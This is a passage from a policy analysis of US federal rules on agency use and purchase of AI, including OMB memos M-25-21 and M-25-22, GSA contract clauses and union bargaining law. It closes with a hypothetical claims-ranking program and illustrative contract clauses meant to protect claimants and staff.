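Budget director Russell Vought, who was not among the addressees of Kelly and Fitzpatrick's letter, signed the two replacement memos. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, and OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, governs how they buy it.

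The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that this includes AI used to decide on benefits or to hire, pay, promote, evaluate, discipline, dismiss or reassign federal employees. These employment uses cover nearly everything in Senator Mark Kelly's phrase "job assignments, evaluations, or employment decisions". If an agency can't meet the minimum safeguards for a high-impact system, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

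The table compares those safeguards with what Kelly and Fitzpatrick asked for. It includes testing, which only the AFL-CIO explicitly demanded.

| Subject | What agencies must do for high-impact AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before use, assess the likely impact, and monitor results | Any role for workers, or any check on workload and job losses |
| Human judgment | Provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suited to the use | A minimum amount of time, information or authority for the reviewer |
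| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | A duty to explain the decision |
| Notice | List AI uses in a public inventory each year | A duty to tell the people affected, except in pilot programs where possible |
| Consultation | Let users and the public give feedback, "where appropriate" | Consultation with employees' unions |
| Training | Train the people who operate the system | Retraining for people whose work it takes over |

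Federal employees therefore already have a version of the human judgment and recourse that the letter requests. Notice is the weakest area. Someone affected by a limited pilot may have a better chance of hearing about the AI, and of opting out, than someone affected by the full system. A nurse might learn from the public inventory that her hospital uses scheduling software, but not that the software caused her to lose a shift.

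The impact assessment is also narrow. Agencies must estimate costs and savings and consider the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but they need not estimate how many employees the system will displace or how much faster the rest will have to work. Adding those questions would take one paragraph in a revised memorandum, and the answers would inform unions before the software arrived.

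M-25-22 requires AI contracts to support the high-impact safeguards and let the agency test the system regularly. Agencies must use their own data in any independent test, and vendors shouldn't see that data beforehand, so they can't tune their products to pass. Agencies must also convene a team of officials before they buy. OMB suggests members with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, budgeting, law and civil rights, but doesn't mention the employees who will use the product. Putting a nurse on the team buying scheduling software would give workers an early say, though much less than the negotiation the AFL-CIO wants.

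None of this gives anyone a right to sue. OMB says its memo M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. A worker whose agency ignored the memo would have to rely on other laws, a union contract, or pressure from OMB.

### How AI uses escape the safeguards

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, three days before Kelly and Fitzpatrick's letter, to apply the safeguards or stop using high-impact AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that had met the requirements. Others were still working on them, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

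Some agencies instead reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted them from the safeguards, FedScoop reported. The change may be correct, since a general writing assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision. The Small Business Administration, which makes and guarantees loans, identified no high-impact uses.

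Hiring is more worrying. In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If a program scores applicants and a manager makes the final choice, an agency can say that the manager's judgment was the principal basis for the decision. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who made the choices themselves still followed biased recommendations.

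OMB recognizes the problem elsewhere in M-25-21, where it warns that AI can create risks even if it "merely informs" a decision. The president could have OMB apply the safeguards whenever AI materially influences a decision about someone's job or benefits. This would cover many more systems, so the safeguards would have to be lighter for minor ones, such as programs that sort email, or agencies would spend too much time assessing them.

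### The conditions this administration attaches to AI

The neutrality rules show that the administration is willing to use its purchasing power over AI companies. Before buying an LLM, agencies must ask for the developer's rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and a way for users to report biased output. OMB also told agencies to make the relevant terms "material" to payment, so a company that knowingly lies to the government about them can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default.

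Agencies must already give employees a way to complain that a chatbot's answer is politically slanted. A worker clause could extend that channel to complaints that a program wrongly marked someone as unproductive.

GSA's final AI contract clause overrides any conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Will (2026) adds in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to disclose a change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate.

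GSA weakened other parts of the clause after companies objected. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text includes changes requested by industry groups. GSA removed the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" and now requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factually. The clause also doesn't normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business. A rule on worker protection would probably meet similar resistance, and requiring only reasonable efforts to keep a human involved would give workers little protection.

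Another weakness is that the government depends on what vendors disclose. Hickok (2026) criticized the neutrality memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Vendors could also grade themselves generously on worker protection. It would be safer to require features an agency can check itself, such as a button that lets an employee override a recommendation.

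The neutrality memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. But the administration can hardly object in principle to setting conditions on AI purchases, so it would have to object to the particular conditions Kelly and Fitzpatrick want.

### The legal limits on conditions for contractors

Presidents base most purchasing conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Courts have often accepted conditions only loosely connected to efficiency. In 1979, a federal appeals court let President Jimmy Carter deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his voluntary limits on wage and price increases, partly because lower inflation would save the government money.

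In more recent rulings, courts have given presidents less room to set conditions for contractors. Three appeals courts ruled against Biden's requirement that federal contractors have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. Appeals courts split over his $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees, which Trump revoked in March 2025. A requirement that AI software explain its output is much easier to connect to efficiency than either of those rules, because a government office that can't tell why a program rejected a claim will have trouble correcting mistakes.

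Labor law is a separate obstacle. Under the National Labor Relations Act, employers may generally hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay. In 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered the government not to contract with companies that did so. The next year, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck the order down. It found that Clinton was setting "a broad policy governing the behavior of thousands of American companies" rather than acting like an ordinary customer. Because the act left the choice to hire permanent replacements to employers, the court held that a purchasing order could not take it away.

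Under Reich, courts would probably strike down an order requiring every federal contractor to bargain with its unions before adopting AI. Requiring bargaining over every such decision would redraw, for a large part of the economy, the line the Supreme Court drew in Fibreboard and First National.

A duty to inform workers is more likely to survive a court challenge. In 2003 the same court upheld President George W. Bush's order requiring contractors to post notices telling employees about their right not to join a union or pay for its political activity. A rule requiring notice of existing rights is easier to defend than one that creates new rights. Contractors would therefore have a stronger case against a rule requiring them to disclose how their scheduling software works, but such a rule wouldn't obviously fail under Reich.

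The president could more easily defend contract conditions in court if they covered only the people doing the government's work. In 1993 the Supreme Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a union agreement on the cleanup of Boston Harbor, because the agency was managing a particular project as a private owner might. Similarly, a federal agency that hires a company to answer its telephone calls could reasonably require the company not to use software to discipline the workers on those calls for taking too long, since callers with complicated problems need the time. The clause would not protect the company's employees who answer calls for an airline.

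The administration has sometimes been less cautious about contractors' workforces. In January 2025 Trump required contractors to certify that they run no illegal diversity programs, and made their compliance with discrimination law material to payment. According to GSA instructions, a newer clause in the labor part of the acquisition rules requires contractors to supply reports and open their books and records. Trump's order has a legal advantage over Clinton's because it is presented as enforcing duties that contractors already have. The parts of the AFL-CIO program that restate existing law, such as the ban on discriminatory algorithms, would have the same advantage.

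### Federal employees' right to bargain over technology

Even when fully in force, federal employees' bargaining rights are weaker than those of private workers. Federal employees can't legally strike, and most can't bargain over pay. A 1978 law also lets an agency refuse to negotiate over "the technology, methods, and means of performing work". But if the agency introduces a program, it must negotiate over the procedures for doing so and over arrangements for employees harmed by the change. A union could therefore seek training and a transition period, but it ordinarily couldn't make the agency negotiate over whether to buy the program.

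In 2021, Biden ordered federal agencies to negotiate with unions over technology. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He could tell agencies to resume these negotiations without new legislation, and this would probably give workers more say than anything else he could sign in a day.

Trump has instead restricted collective bargaining by federal employees. The 1978 law lets a president exclude agencies from bargaining if their main work concerns intelligence, investigation or national security, and if applying the law to them would be incompatible with national security. On March 27, 2025, he used that power to exclude most or all of several large departments, including Defense, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Treasury. Unions estimate that this affected about one million employees. A second order in August added NASA and the National Weather Service, among others.

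The administration argued that bargaining could delay work vital to national security. The unions replied that the president was punishing them for suing him, and cited complaints in a White House fact sheet about unions' hostility to his agenda. Judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the March order for some unions in 2025, but appeals courts put both rulings on hold. Several agencies then canceled their union contracts. The security argument seems weak for many of the employees involved, such as staff who process veterans' disability claims, but courts usually defer to presidents on national security.

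Fitzpatrick and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, wrote the Protect America's Workforce Act to cancel the March order and restore the contracts. House leaders did not schedule a vote, so supporters collected the 218 signatures needed to force one. The House passed the bill 231 to 195 on December 11, 2025, the day OMB issued its neutrality memorandum. Twenty Republicans voted for it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and it becomes law.

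The bill would restore the old rights without expanding them. A union at Veterans Affairs could again negotiate over how the department introduces scheduling software, but the department could still refuse to discuss whether to buy it.

### An agency buys software to triage claims

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a week but has enough staff to decide only 9,000. It buys a program that ranks claims by how likely they are to qualify, and employees work from the top of the list. Each week, the backlog of low-ranked claims grows by 1,000. If the mix of claims stays similar, newer claims will keep ranking above those in the backlog. After ten weeks, 10,000 people will be waiting, and some may never get a decision.

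The program has not denied any of these claims, so there is no decision to appeal. The agency might call the program low-impact because employees decide every claim they open. OMB's list of risks includes AI that "silently declines to take an action", which describes this fairly well. But requiring human review of every denial would not help the people at the bottom of the program's list.

The program might also affect the staff. If it assigns claims and times the work, employees who get the most complicated claims will look slow. The clauses below apply the letter's general requests to both groups. They are illustrative, since Kelly and Fitzpatrick proposed no wording.

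| Clause in plain words | Could the president impose it alone? |
|---|---|
| The seller's program must show which facts raised or lowered each claim's rank. | Yes, as a requirement for the product |
| The agency must test the program on its own past claims, with claims staff taking part, before it signs. | Yes; OMB already wants testing where practicable, but staff have no guaranteed role |
| An employee with power to decide must open every claim within 30 days, whatever its rank. | Yes, but Congress would have to fund any extra staff |
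| The agency must tell claimants that software ranked their claim and how to ask for a person to look at it. | Yes; Biden required notice after adverse decisions |
| Employees may change a rank without penalty, and the program must record their reason. | Yes |
| The agency may not discipline an employee on the program's figures until the employee has seen and answered them. | Yes, in addition to existing civil service protections |
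| The agency must give the union 60 days' notice and negotiate before using the program. | Yes, but where Trump has ended bargaining he would first have to restore it |
| The seller must bargain with its own employees before using AI anywhere in its business. | Probably not, because of Reich |
| The seller must compensate any claimant or employee the program harms. | Mostly no; he can withhold payment, but a general right to sue needs legislation |

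The 30-day clause would probably help claimants most. An employee who opens a low-ranked claim may find that the program misread a form, and the agency can easily measure whether it meets the deadline. The clause would also limit what the agency gains from the ranking, because staff would have to spend time on claims that are likely to fail.

GSA's new clause applies to LLMs, so it wouldn't cover a ranking program that uses an ordinary statistical model. OMB's purchasing memorandum covers AI more generally and would be a better place for these clauses, with matching instructions on use in M-25-21. A vendor could still build the explanations and override button for the government and leave them out of the version it sells to private insurers, so Kelly and Fitzpatrick's hope that public purchasing would "set the standard" depends on vendors finding it cheaper to sell a single version.

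The agency would also have to choose what to do with the time it saves. If the program cuts the work on each claim by a tenth, the same staff could decide 10,000 claims a week, and the backlog would stop growing. Or the agency could dismiss a tenth of its staff and keep deciding 9,000. None of the clauses in the table would prevent the dismissals, but the president could tell agencies to clear their backlogs before cutting jobs.
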